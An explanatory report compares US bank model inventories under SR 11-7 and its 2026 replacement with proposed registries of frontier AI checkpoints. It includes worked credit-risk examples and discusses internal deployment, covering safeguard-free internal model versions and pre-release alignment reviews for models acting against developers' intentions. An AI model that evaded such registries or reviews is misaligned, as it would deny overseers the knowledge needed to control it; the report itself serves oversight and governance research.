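# Bank model inventories as a precedent for registries of AI checkpoints

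## What is a model inventory, and what is an AI checkpoint?

A model inventory is a bank's firm-wide record of its quantitative models, with an entry for each one. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to estimate how much they could lose in a recession. In April 2011 two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance telling US banks to keep an inventory. Bankers know the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

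A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights at one point in training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, save many checkpoints and make further versions from some of them. Staff may work with one of these versions for weeks before the public can, and some versions never leave the company. A developer that wanted to keep track of them all would need a list. Banks have kept lists of their in-house models for years, and some of that experience may carry over to checkpoints.

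### A credit-scoring formula

Take a bank that receives applications for a credit card and wants to estimate the chance that each applicant will stop paying. Its analysts study the records of past customers and fit a formula to them. A toy version, with invented numbers, combines three facts about the applicant into a score:

s = −4 + 4u + 0.8m − 0.1y

Here u is the share of her existing credit limits in use, m is the number of payments she missed in the last two years, and y is the length of her credit history in years. A second step turns the score into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Someone who uses half her limits, missed one payment and has an eight-year history scores −4 + 2 + 0.8 − 0.8 = −2, which gives a probability of about 12%. Without the missed payment she would score −2.8, or about 6%. If the bank turns down everyone above 10%, it rejects her because of the missed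 payment.

The formula is a model in the banking sense. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. A model has an input part (the applicant's record), a processing part (the formula) and a reporting part (the figure given to whoever approves the card). A method that uses expert opinion as its input also counts if its output is a number.

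Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The card formula would be wrong if a programmer typed 0.08 where the analysts had written 0.8. Misuse is harder to spot. If a manager in another department used the formula to judge loans to small firms, every calculation would still be correct, but the estimates would mean very little because nobody fitted the formula to small firms.

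The Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Bank Model Risk Management* (2021), a note for bank supervisors, describes a costly example from American mortgage lending before 2007. In the 1990s a home buyer who borrowed 90 to 95 percent of a property's value had to buy insurance that protected the bank. In the following decade lenders dropped that requirement and stopped asking for a deposit. Their models were still based on the 1990s, so the models underestimated the losses that falling house prices would cause. Models with the same flaw helped to set banks' capital, which absorbs losses, and many banks turned out to have too little. Lenders' choice to relax their standards was also to blame, but the models led banks to underestimate what that choice might cost them.

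Banks guard against model risk mainly through validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check that it works as intended and that its limits are known. A validator of the card formula would ask whether the three facts are sensible predictors, check whether today's applicants still resemble the customers in the old records, and compare forecasts with results. If the formula gave 10,000 cardholders an average default chance of 6%, roughly 600 should default, and 1,100 defaults would call for an explanation. The underlying principle in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued as letter SR 11-7, is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have no stake in the outcome and enough influence to get a model changed. They need that influence because finding the mistyped 0.08 protects the bank only if the error is corrected.

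The model owner is the person or unit accountable for a model's use and performance, here probably the head of the card business. A risk tier is a grade that sets how closely the bank checks a model. The Toronto Centre describes a grid for rating each model low, moderate or high on its complexity and on how much depends on it.

Someone who did not build the card formula can learn from its inventory entry that it exists, who owns it, whether anyone has validated it and what staff may use it for. The small-business manager could have looked there first. A firm-wide list can also show how models depend on one another. The card formula's output may feed the bank's estimate of total losses, which may feed its capital plan, and all three may draw on the same credit-bureau data. One bad data file could then corrupt all three, and each department would see only its own part of the damage. For this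 reason, the 2011 guidance called for one party to be in charge of a list of all models, even where each line of business already kept its own.

### How US banks are supervised

Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. All three send examiners to inspect banks, and the findings of these examinations are normally confidential. The Toronto Centre recommends that examiners review a bank's important models in rotation, each alongside the business that relies on it. For example, they would review mortgage-default models while inspecting mortgage lending. Examiners who find a weakness can issue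 a matter requiring attention, a confidential written notice of a problem that the bank must correct. For more serious problems, an agency can seek a consent order, a public and legally binding order that the bank agrees to accept.

SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, a statement by regulators of what they consider good practice. The Federal Reserve (2021) confirmed in a formal rule that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agencies do not take enforcement actions based on it. Banks still had reason to take it seriously, because the agencies can act against unsafe or unsound practices, which can include careless handling of models. "Duty" is therefore a slightly loose word for what banks have had since 2011. The guidance also reached banks in stages, and the FDIC adopted it only in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

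On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a weaker text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

### From one training effort to many models

A bank's analysts might refit the card formula once a year. Training a large language model is much messier. The clearest public view of the process comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models together with the data and the intermediate steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

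Training began with pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. The result was Olmo 3 Base, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the team turned it into an assistant, first by training it to imitate good answers and then by using pairs of better and worse answers to teach it preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

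The team applied these steps to Base in several ways. One route produced Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and another produced Instruct, which replies briefly. For a third group, RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Base, with separate versions for mathematics, code and other skills. The release lists fourteen named models, counting both sizes and a later round of updates. Twelve of them descend from the two Base models. From here on, this report calls such models variants, meaning models derived from another model by further training or by compression.

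Named models are a small, visible part of the checkpoints that developers produce. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of a smaller and older Olmo model, one for every thousand training steps from the start to step 36,000. Those steps used about 76 billion of roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, so the 37 checkpoints cover only about 3.5 percent of the model's training. Post-training adds another kind of checkpoint, because Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings. These counts show that checkpoints accumulate quickly even in a small project, but they cannot be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because Olmo models are modest next to those of the frontier companies and Olmo's developers want outsiders to see everything.

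A model family can also span more than one company. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Zephyr among its models, an assistant that Hugging Face made from a base model by the French developer Mistral. For each downloaded model, the paper records a snapshot hash, which is a string of characters that identifies one exact version of the files. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would need more than a name like "Zephyr".

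Frontier developers have the same problem, and for them it also affects safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also has other versions, including a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the card's test results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place. Results can differ sharply between versions. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect cyber work and pass it to that older model. Someone who used the Fable 5 results to judge Mythos 5 would therefore underestimate its ability in these areas.

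### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work. A checkpoint stored on a disk is therefore not deployed until, for example, employees start using it to write the company's code.

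Kwon and Casper described how companies' internal AI systems tend to differ from the public versions. Companies often remove safeguards from internal systems, because the users are employees and a model that refuses nothing is more useful for research. Internal systems may also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. The work can also have higher stakes, especially when a company uses one model to help build the next.

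Developers can use a model internally for weeks before any outside release. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review that checked for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. It published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave access only to a limited set of partners. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026), staff at OpenAI seem to have worked with GPT-5.5 before its release, and staff at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 before theirs. Outsiders mostly have to infer such use. Internal models don't draw the user complaints, independent tests and press coverage that products do, and Kwon and Casper concluded that regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist or what people use them for.

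### What a checkpoint registry is for

A checkpoint registry is a developer's record of its checkpoints and variants, with an entry for each one it tracks. Someone who consults it should be able to learn:

- which version is running, down to the exact files
- who may use it, and for what
- which tests that version has passed, as opposed to its parent or its public sibling
- who answers for it if something goes wrong.

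Some AI companies already record part of this, and researchers have proposed fuller schemes. The questions resemble those the small-business manager should have asked about the card formula.

That resemblance draws people to the bank example. For fifteen years, US supervisors have asked private firms to list risky software that the firms build for themselves and that customers never see, and the list was supposed to include models still under development. A similar list could cover internal AI checkpoints, which a rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would miss.

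Several papers have already compared banking and AI more broadly. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites SR 11-7 as an example of non-binding guidelines for algorithms inside firms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls banking the "most mature codification" of model risk management, a discipline that applies wherever people hand important decisions to models. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposed a warning system for internal frontier AI modelled on Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. It would automatically require stronger safeguards from companies that scaled up their models faster. But Mehta draws mainly on bank capital rules, and having well-developed rules doesn't mean that the lists banks keep under them are complete, or that they prevent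 losses.

There are also reasons for doubt on the AI side. Bank examiners can ask to see a bank's inventory, whereas Kwon and Casper found that AI law, as of January 2026, required very little disclosure about internal systems. They also pointed out that a company may keep adjusting an internal model without issuing a new version, which makes it unclear when the registry needs a new entry. Banks face a similar problem each time an analyst refits the card formula, and under the 2011 guidance the answer depended on whether the changed model needed its own validation.

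## What did US guidance tell banks to record about each model?

The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin sent to national banks in May of that year, has one sentence telling banks that they should keep a company-wide "catalogue of models and their applications". The OCC gave no further detail about what the catalogue should contain. The sentence appears under documentation, near a remark that written records preserve a bank's knowledge when its key modellers leave. Nearly everything else in the bulletin is about validation. The OCC had seen banks seriously harm their profits and reputation by relying on wrong price estimates or reading too much into a model's results. It wanted independent reviewers to approve each model before it went into everyday use. It also wanted internal auditors to verify that no model was used without that approval, which they could hardly do without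 a list.

The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover bulletin for the 2011 guidance, replaced that text. The new guidance kept the focus on validation but also covered the development and use of models and the controls around them. It gave the inventory its own heading and two paragraphs. Under the FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the guidance generally covered FDIC-supervised banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and smaller ones only if their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The agencies replaced all of this in April 2026.

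The Federal Reserve and OCC used "should" in nearly every request in the two paragraphs, which in guidance creates no legal duty. A few models also fell under binding rules. The Federal Reserve noted in its 2011 letter that some bank capital rules explicitly require validation, so a bank subject to them had to validate those models regardless of the guidance.

### Models in use, in development and recently retired

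The first paragraph asked banks to keep "a comprehensive set of information" on models in use, models "under development for implementation", and recently retired models. The agencies didn't explain this choice, but the rest of the guidance suggests some reasons. They wanted validators to check a model before its first use, and validators can plan that work only if they know about the model while analysts are still building it. Records of retired models are useful because a bank may stop using a pricing formula and still hold thousands of loans priced with it. Someone who later finds an error in the formula will want to know which loans it affected.

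"Under development for implementation" seems to cover a model that a business unit intends to use, but probably not an analyst's experiment that nobody plans to use. The agencies did not say how recent "recently" is, or who should keep the firm-wide list. In an earlier passage on policies in the same guidance, they asked for "an inventory of models in use" and left out the other two groups, so a bank that wrote its internal policy from that passage alone would have ended up with a shorter list.

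### What an entry contained

In the second paragraph, the agencies said that an entry should describe the model's purpose, the products it covers, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use. They called it "useful" to list the inputs and their sources, the components (which may include other models), and the outputs. The entry should also show whether the model is working properly, when it was last updated, and any exceptions to policy. An exception is a departure from the bank's own rules, such as using a model before validation is finished. The remaining items are the names of the people responsible for development and validation, the dates of past and planned validation work, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

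That last item amounts to an expiry date. The agencies assumed that a model would eventually stop working because markets and customers change, and they wanted banks to estimate in advance when that might happen.

The paragraph omits some fairly basic items, including an identifier, a version number and a risk rating. It includes the names of developers and validators among the items to record, but not the name of the model owner, although the guidance elsewhere makes the owner ultimately accountable for the model. The agencies described the list as "general guidelines" and let the amount of detail vary with the complexity of the model and the bank.

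The OCC filled most of these gaps in August 2021, in a handbook for its examiners. The handbook lists 23 items that an inventory "may include", and by a rough match, 11 of them go beyond the 2011 paragraph. The table groups all 23 by the question each one answers.

| Question | Items with a counterpart in 2011 | Items the OCC added in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | | Identifier; version; whether the bank or a third party developed it; type of technology |
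| What stage has it reached? | Last update; period of expected validity | Status (for example in development, in production, decommissioned); approval date or timeline |
| Who is responsible? | Individuals responsible for development and validation | Owner and users, by title or group |
| What may staff use it for? | Purpose and products; actual or expected usage; restrictions | |
| What is it connected to? | Inputs and components; outputs and their intended use; whether one model's output feeds another | |
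| How risky is it, and has anyone checked it? | Validation dates, results and material changes | Type and level of risk |
| What is wrong with it? | Whether it works properly; exceptions to policy | Issues or limitations; progress in fixing issues; overlays |

An overlay is an adjustment that staff make by judgement to a model's inputs or outputs to compensate for a known weakness. If a bank built a loss model on data from calm years, it might add 10% to every forecast until it has better data. It makes sense to record overlays because decision-makers see the adjusted figure, and validators may have tested only the model's unadjusted output.

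The handbook repeats the same 23 items as a checklist for examinations. Examiners first verify that the bank has an up-to-date, bank-wide inventory and has made someone responsible for it. They then consider whether the level of detail suits the bank's models. A bank with a few simple models could leave out many of the items and still satisfy an examiner.

### Who keeps the list accurate

An inventory's keeper relies on others to report models, and the Federal Reserve and OCC gave that job to model owners, who usually work in the business unit that uses the model. Owners were to "promptly identify new or changed models", make sure models in use had been validated and approved, and give validators the information they needed.

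The arrangement gives model owners a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a model invites a review that may delay or restrict it. The agencies did not discuss this problem for the inventory, but they did discuss two similar ones. They warned that users rarely challenge a model whose results favour them, and that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it. Their remedy for the second problem was to reward good documentation. The FDIC added in 2017 that banks should have practices for identifying models across the organisation, so a bank could not just wait for owners to come forward.

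The second group is control staff, who belong to the bank's risk department and are independent of the business units. They manage validation, and the agencies wanted them to have the authority to restrict a model's use and monitor any limits they set. They could also grant exceptions, such as letting a business unit use a model before validation was complete. These exceptions were to be temporary and come with other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use until then. The OCC noted that senior managers or the board sometimes give this provisional approval themselves.

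The 2011 guidance told internal auditors to assess the "accuracy and completeness of the model inventory". To test accuracy, an auditor can check an entry against the facts, for instance by confirming that the validation listed for March took place. Testing completeness is harder, because the auditor has to look for models that have no entry. The agencies did not prescribe a method for either test. They did ask auditors to stay out of the work they were assessing, so an auditor who had helped to validate models should not assess the overall system.

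Keeping validators independent of developers can be difficult. The OCC observed that lead developers and lead validators tend to have very similar, highly technical skills and may fall into the habit of consulting each other informally. At small banks, one manager may supervise both groups. In that case, the OCC suggested sending disagreements to a management committee, with that manager abstaining from the vote.

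A well-kept inventory also supplies figures for senior managers and the board. The OCC's examples of useful reports include the number of high-risk models, models with overdue validations, models in use without validation, and models running on temporary exemptions. A bank that recorded all 23 items could produce most of these reports by sorting its inventory.

### What counts as one model

To list its models, a bank first has to decide what counts as one. Under the 2011 definition, a model produces estimates. The OCC contrasted models with quantitative tools that apply fixed rules and whose results are certain. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up the balances of all the bank's mortgages is such a tool, but one that projects how many of those borrowers will repay early is a model, even if the two look much the same. The agencies considered spreadsheets and small databases that staff build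 for themselves particularly prone to model risk.

The OCC left each bank to decide which of its tools were models. Two careful banks could therefore classify the same spreadsheet differently, which makes it hard to compare the lengths of their model inventories. Controls on a tool that is not a model "may be significantly less robust" than controls on a model. To limit the harm from misclassification, the OCC recommended an inventory of all quantitative tools, including those that are not models. The FDIC likewise wanted a reasonable control process for simple calculation tools.

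Artificial intelligence made the definition even harder to apply. The OCC noted in 2021 that some AI systems qualify as models, but that AI outputs are not always numbers. It suggested that banks keep an inventory of their *uses* of AI, with a level of risk for each, and manage each accordingly, whether or not they called the system a model.

Models that a bank buys count too. The agencies wanted banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own, with some changes to the process because a vendor may refuse to reveal its code. In that case the bank can vary the inputs and see how the outputs change, compare the results with those of other models, and check forecasts against its own customers' behaviour. In 2000 the OCC had already called it a misconception that a vendor's model needs no checking because it has "met the market test". It reported that banks that checked such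 models properly often found material processing errors.

Many models also contain or feed other models. To value a mortgage, for example, a bank needs an assumption about how fast borrowers will repay, which usually comes from a separate model. The OCC held in 2000 that the repayment model has its own inputs, processing and outputs and needs separate validation. An inventory that listed only the valuation model would omit the part most likely to go out of date when interest rates move.

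The Federal Reserve and OCC said banks should list any variation of a model that "warrants a separate validation" as a separate model, with cross-references to the other variations. The guidance sets no threshold for how much of the formula must change, so two versions with identical code can still need separate entries if each requires its own validation.

To apply the rule, a bank has to know when a separate validation is warranted. The guidance is less clear about this, but three passages help. Material changes in a model's structure or technique, and any complete redevelopment, need validation before the new version goes live. Smaller adjustments and recalibration (refitting a model's numbers to newer results) need independent review. An existing model that moves to a new application needs the kind of checking that a new model gets.

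The agencies did not define "material". In the OCC's 2021 handbook, the inventory item on validation refers to changes that "management deems to be material", so the bank decides. The OCC's wording on whether material changes need validation also varied. The 2011 text says they "should also be subject to validation". Where the handbook reproduces that passage, they "likely warrant validation", and on the next page they "may warrant validation". The inventory item uses "should". A bank that wanted fewer validations, and so fewer entries, could find some support in the weaker wording.

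### A worked example

Suppose a mid-sized bank has a formula that estimates the chance that a home buyer will fall behind on a mortgage. The bank, people and numbers in this example are invented. In April 2022, the formula's inventory entry, with all 23 items, might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MTG-014 |
| Version | 2.3 |
| Developer | In-house |
| Technology | Logistic regression, the same type of formula as the credit-card score |
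| Status | In production |
| Approval date | 14 March 2022 |
| Last update | 10 January 2022 |
| Expected to remain valid until | March 2025 |
| Owner and users | Owner: head of home lending. Users: loan officers, finance department |
| Individuals responsible | Development: Ana Ruiz. Validation: Tom Beck |
| Purpose and products | Chance that a borrower with a fixed-rate loan on their own home falls 90 days behind within a year |
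| Usage | Screening of applicants; about 20,000 new loans a year |
| Restrictions | No loans on rental property; no loans above 95% of the home's value |
| Inputs and components | Income and debts from the application; credit score from a vendor's model (VEN-003); home value from the bank's price model (HPI-002) |
| Outputs and intended use | A probability; loan officers reject applicants above 4% |
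| Dependency | Output feeds the loan-loss forecast (LOSS-007) |
| Type and level of risk | Credit; high |
| Validation | Full validation February 2022, result "fit for purpose"; next review February 2023; quarterly monitoring; no material changes since |
| Issues or limitations | Few self-employed borrowers in the historical data |
| Issue status | In progress; new data due December 2022 |
| Overlays | 0.5 percentage points added for self-employed applicants |
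| Working properly? | Yes, at the last quarterly check |
| Exceptions to policy | None |

A year later, the monitoring team compares forecasts with results. The model gave the 20,000 new borrowers an average 2% chance of falling behind, so about 400 should have done so. Instead, 500 did, or 2.5%. If borrowers ran into trouble independently of one another, chance alone would usually move the total by only 20 or so in either direction. Ana Ruiz therefore recalibrates the formula by raising the constant, the fixed number at the start of the score, and leaves the inputs and their weights unchanged.

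A 2% chance means odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and a 2.5% chance means odds of about 0.0256, which is about 1.26 times as high. In this type of formula, adding a number to the score multiplies the odds by e raised to that number. Since e^0.23 is about 1.26, she adds 0.23, which raises a borrower's predicted chance from 2% to 2.5%. Every borrower's score rises by the same amount, so the ranking from safest to riskiest doesn't change.

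An independent reviewer checks her work, and the bank decides that the change is not material. The bank keeps a single entry, changes the version to 2.4, and updates the dates and the validation note. The dependency line shows that the loan-loss forecast uses these probabilities, so the forecast's owner should expect higher numbers.

The bank could reasonably have called the change material. An applicant who scored 3.5% under version 2.3 scores about 4.4% under version 2.4, above the 4% limit, so the bank now turns away people whom it would have accepted a month earlier. Version 2.4 would then have needed validation before it went live and, on a literal reading of the 2011 sentence, might have needed its own entry as well. The OCC's handbook suggests a simpler course: recording the material change under the planned validation work in the existing entry. That seems sensible when the new version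 fully replaces the old one. If the bank kept version 2.3 for older loans and used 2.4 for new ones, the case for two entries would be much stronger, because both versions would be in use.

In the autumn of 2023 the bank starts lending to landlords, and the landlord team wants to use version 2.4 unchanged. But its inventory entry rules out loans on rental property. The exclusion is justified because a landlord's ability to pay depends on tenants and rents, and the historical data contain no landlords. The February 2022 validation therefore provides little evidence about how the formula will perform on them.

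The landlord version needs a separate validation, so it gets its own entry, MTG-021. Much of the entry is copied from the first, including the formula, the technology and the vendor's credit score. The owner is now the head of landlord lending, the purpose and restrictions are different, and the validation line shows a planned date but no result. Each entry refers to the other, so if Tom Beck later finds a fault in the vendor's score, he can see that it affects two lending businesses.

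The landlord team wants to start lending in November, before the validators can finish. Control staff grant an exception and record its terms in the entry: no more than 200 loans, a loan officer's own review of each one, and an end date of 31 March 2024. The entry also includes a warning to users that the estimates are unproven for this group, because the bank has no history of landlord loans to test against. If the validators have not finished by 1 April and nobody has extended the exception, the landlord team has to stop using the formula.

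## What do bank regulators ask for now?

US regulators ask for less than they did in 2011. The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC covers model inventories in two sentences, neither of which tells banks to keep one. The guidance calls it "common industry practice" for banks to keep comprehensive information on models under development or in use, and says that an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together.

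| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of the inventory | Banks "should maintain" it | "Common industry practice" |
| Models covered | In use, under development for implementation, recently retired | Under development or in use |
| Contents | A list of items, from purpose to validation dates | "Sufficient information to understand model risks" |
| Variations of a model | Separate entry if the variation warrants separate validation | No rule |
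| Internal audit | Assesses the inventory's accuracy and completeness | Evaluates model risk practices in general |
| Existing model, new use | Needs the kind of checking a new model gets | Sound practice involves "considering additional analysis" |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that produces estimates |
| Banks addressed | For the FDIC, generally those with $1 billion or more in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion |
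| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on the same day, including the 23 inventory items and the matching checklist. This may not change much at a large bank that built its database years ago. A bank that wants to understand its models' combined risk still has to record which models supply inputs to others, because the agencies define that risk partly by the models' dependencies and shared data.

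The loss of the rule on variations could matter more. In the invented mortgage example, the rule gave the landlord version of the formula a separate entry, with its own owner and an empty validation line that anyone could see. The agencies still warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, but the bank could now just write a short analysis and add a line to the existing entry. That might be enough if the analysis is good, but the added line would be easier to overlook.

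The omission of retired models is a smaller gap, though it could make an error in an old formula harder to trace.

The most serious loss is probably that the agencies no longer ask internal auditors to look for models missing from the inventory. This matters because model owners have a reason not to report their models. Auditors can still do this check as part of a general review.

The 2026 text is slightly wider in one respect. The 2011 text covered models "under development for implementation", which seemed to leave out experiments that nobody planned to use. The 2026 text drops "for implementation". It is hard to know whether the agencies meant anything by this. The change creates no new request, because they are describing what banks commonly do.

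Much of the 2011 approach to checking models survives. The agencies still describe effective challenge as part of sound practice, and the principles still apply to vendors' models. Validation still generally comes before first use, but if staff urgently need a model sooner, its use may be limited. Even for a model that a bank considers immaterial, the agencies say the bank should at least identify it and watch for conditions that would make it material, which is difficult without some kind of list.

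### A narrower definition and fewer banks

The 2011 definition covered methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. In 2026 the agencies dropped "mathematical" and added "complex", without specifying how complex a method has to be. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

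These exclusions mostly match the OCC's earlier distinction between models and simpler tools. The credit-card formula is harder to classify. It has three inputs and fits on one line, so a card manager could argue that it isn't complex. A validator could reply that analysts fitted it to past customers with a statistical method and that the bank uses it to turn people away. The validator has the better argument, but the old definition clearly covered the formula.

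The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. If the card formula wrongly rejected 10,000 good customers, the bank would lose some profit and the customers would lose access to credit. A bank could easily read the new definition as covering only its own loss.

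According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance generally does not apply to models at banks below the $30 billion threshold unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk. The agencies say a smaller bank could have such exposure if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. If the invented mortgage bank had $20 billion in assets, it would have to judge whether its exposure was significant. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

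The agencies attributed the changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted each bank to match its effort to its risks, and they reasoned that smaller banks already had controls suited to their size. They also said that a bank would not face criticism for not following the text.

These are fair reasons for letting a small bank do less, but weaker ones for dropping the variation rule or the completeness audit at the largest banks, which have the most models to track. The 2011 guidance already let the level of detail vary with a bank's size and complexity. The Federal Reserve did not explain in its covering letter what supervisors had learned about inventories in particular, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old list was useless, too expensive or merely unpopular.

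### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models in a footnote, and the only reason they gave was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a fraud detector trained on past card transactions, but not a generative chatbot that answers customers' questions. For anything excluded, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management "should guide" its choice of controls, one of the few places where they kept the word "should".

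There is a reasonable case for waiting to write detailed guidance on chatbots. Validators can test the card formula by comparing forecast defaults with actual ones, but they can't check a chatbot's answers that way. A vendor may also update the underlying system several times a year, so guidance written in April could be out of date by Christmas. But a bank can record that it uses a chatbot, who is responsible for it and what it may do long before anyone agrees on how to validate it. The OCC suggested an inventory of AI uses in its 2021 handbook, but that suggestion lapsed when it withdrew the handbook.

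The boundary is also awkward when one system feeds another. Suppose a bank uses a language model to estimate applicants' income from their bank statements, then enters the estimate into its mortgage formula. The formula is in scope but the language model is not, although a wrong income estimate changes the predicted chance of default. A careful validator of the formula would ask where the estimate came from. But the bank could leave the language model off its inventory and still match the common practice the agencies describe.

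American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion column, criticizes the AI exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agentic systems. It cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth probably started from very few cases, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the figure is not specific to banks. The column's stronger point is that the agencies removed a framework before they had a replacement.

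The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments and doesn't itself require banks to do anything. It is unclear whether the agencies had issued it by the end of November. Meanwhile, Reuters reported in June and October on the questions examiners were asking banks about AI.

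### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The title is misleading to readers who know the term from AI safety, where it usually means a system far more capable than people. The OCC took the phrase from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence in law, along with their future potential.

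The OCC (2026) says in the framework that the April guidance covers non-generative, non-agentic models and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic ones. The framework describes 16 components, such as data governance, cybersecurity and testing. Examiners may use them to decide what to look at, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly.

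Under the framework, a bank may classify an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given it, and how closely they oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. However, the April guidance does not define a program as a model if it follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so a bank that listed only its models would leave out the OCC's payment agent.

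The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the lowest tier covers tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, and the highest covers partly or fully autonomous uses that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC did not attach a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls to the tiers.

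None of the 16 components is devoted to an inventory, but two law firms report that the OCC mentions one in some of them. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC contemplates an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring, and backup plans in case the system stops working. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar list that also includes the system's autonomy and origin, and reports that a "complete inventory" may support a bank's governance of AI. The wording is permissive throughout, so the framework doesn't require a bank to have an inventory, though an examiner could ask to see one.

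The inventory in these summaries lists uses, whereas the 2011 inventory listed models. Suppose a bank licenses one language model and uses it to draft internal memos, answer customers' questions and release payments that the fraud team has blocked. A list of models could cover all three uses with one entry. A list of uses would have three entries, probably in different risk tiers, and the entry for releasing payments would show that the system can act without a person's approval. If the vendor replaced the model, the bank would need to find and reconsider all three entries. Neither law firm's summary includes the exact model version among the inventory's fields, so a bank that followed only those summaries might not know which version each team was using.

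Mayer Brown describes several OCC suggestions that would make the entries more useful. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what a system is for, what it may access and when a person must step in. It may state these limits in terms that staff can test, such as "may refund up to $50 without approval" rather than "helps with customer service." A system approved for internal research may need another review before customers encounter it or the bank relies on it for decisions. If a system acts outside its approved purpose, the bank may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

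Law firms have added advice that is sensible but does not come from the OCC. Mayer Brown recommends that a bank list each agent separately when a vendor runs several on its behalf, and that the vendor keep the bank's entries current. A second article in the National Law Review advises banks to include proposed uses and AI features in products they buy. This would catch AI features that suppliers add to software the bank has used for years, which is a common problem.

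The framework applies only to OCC examinations, which cover national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. State supervisors issued a separate framework for examining AI in September 2026 through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the euro area

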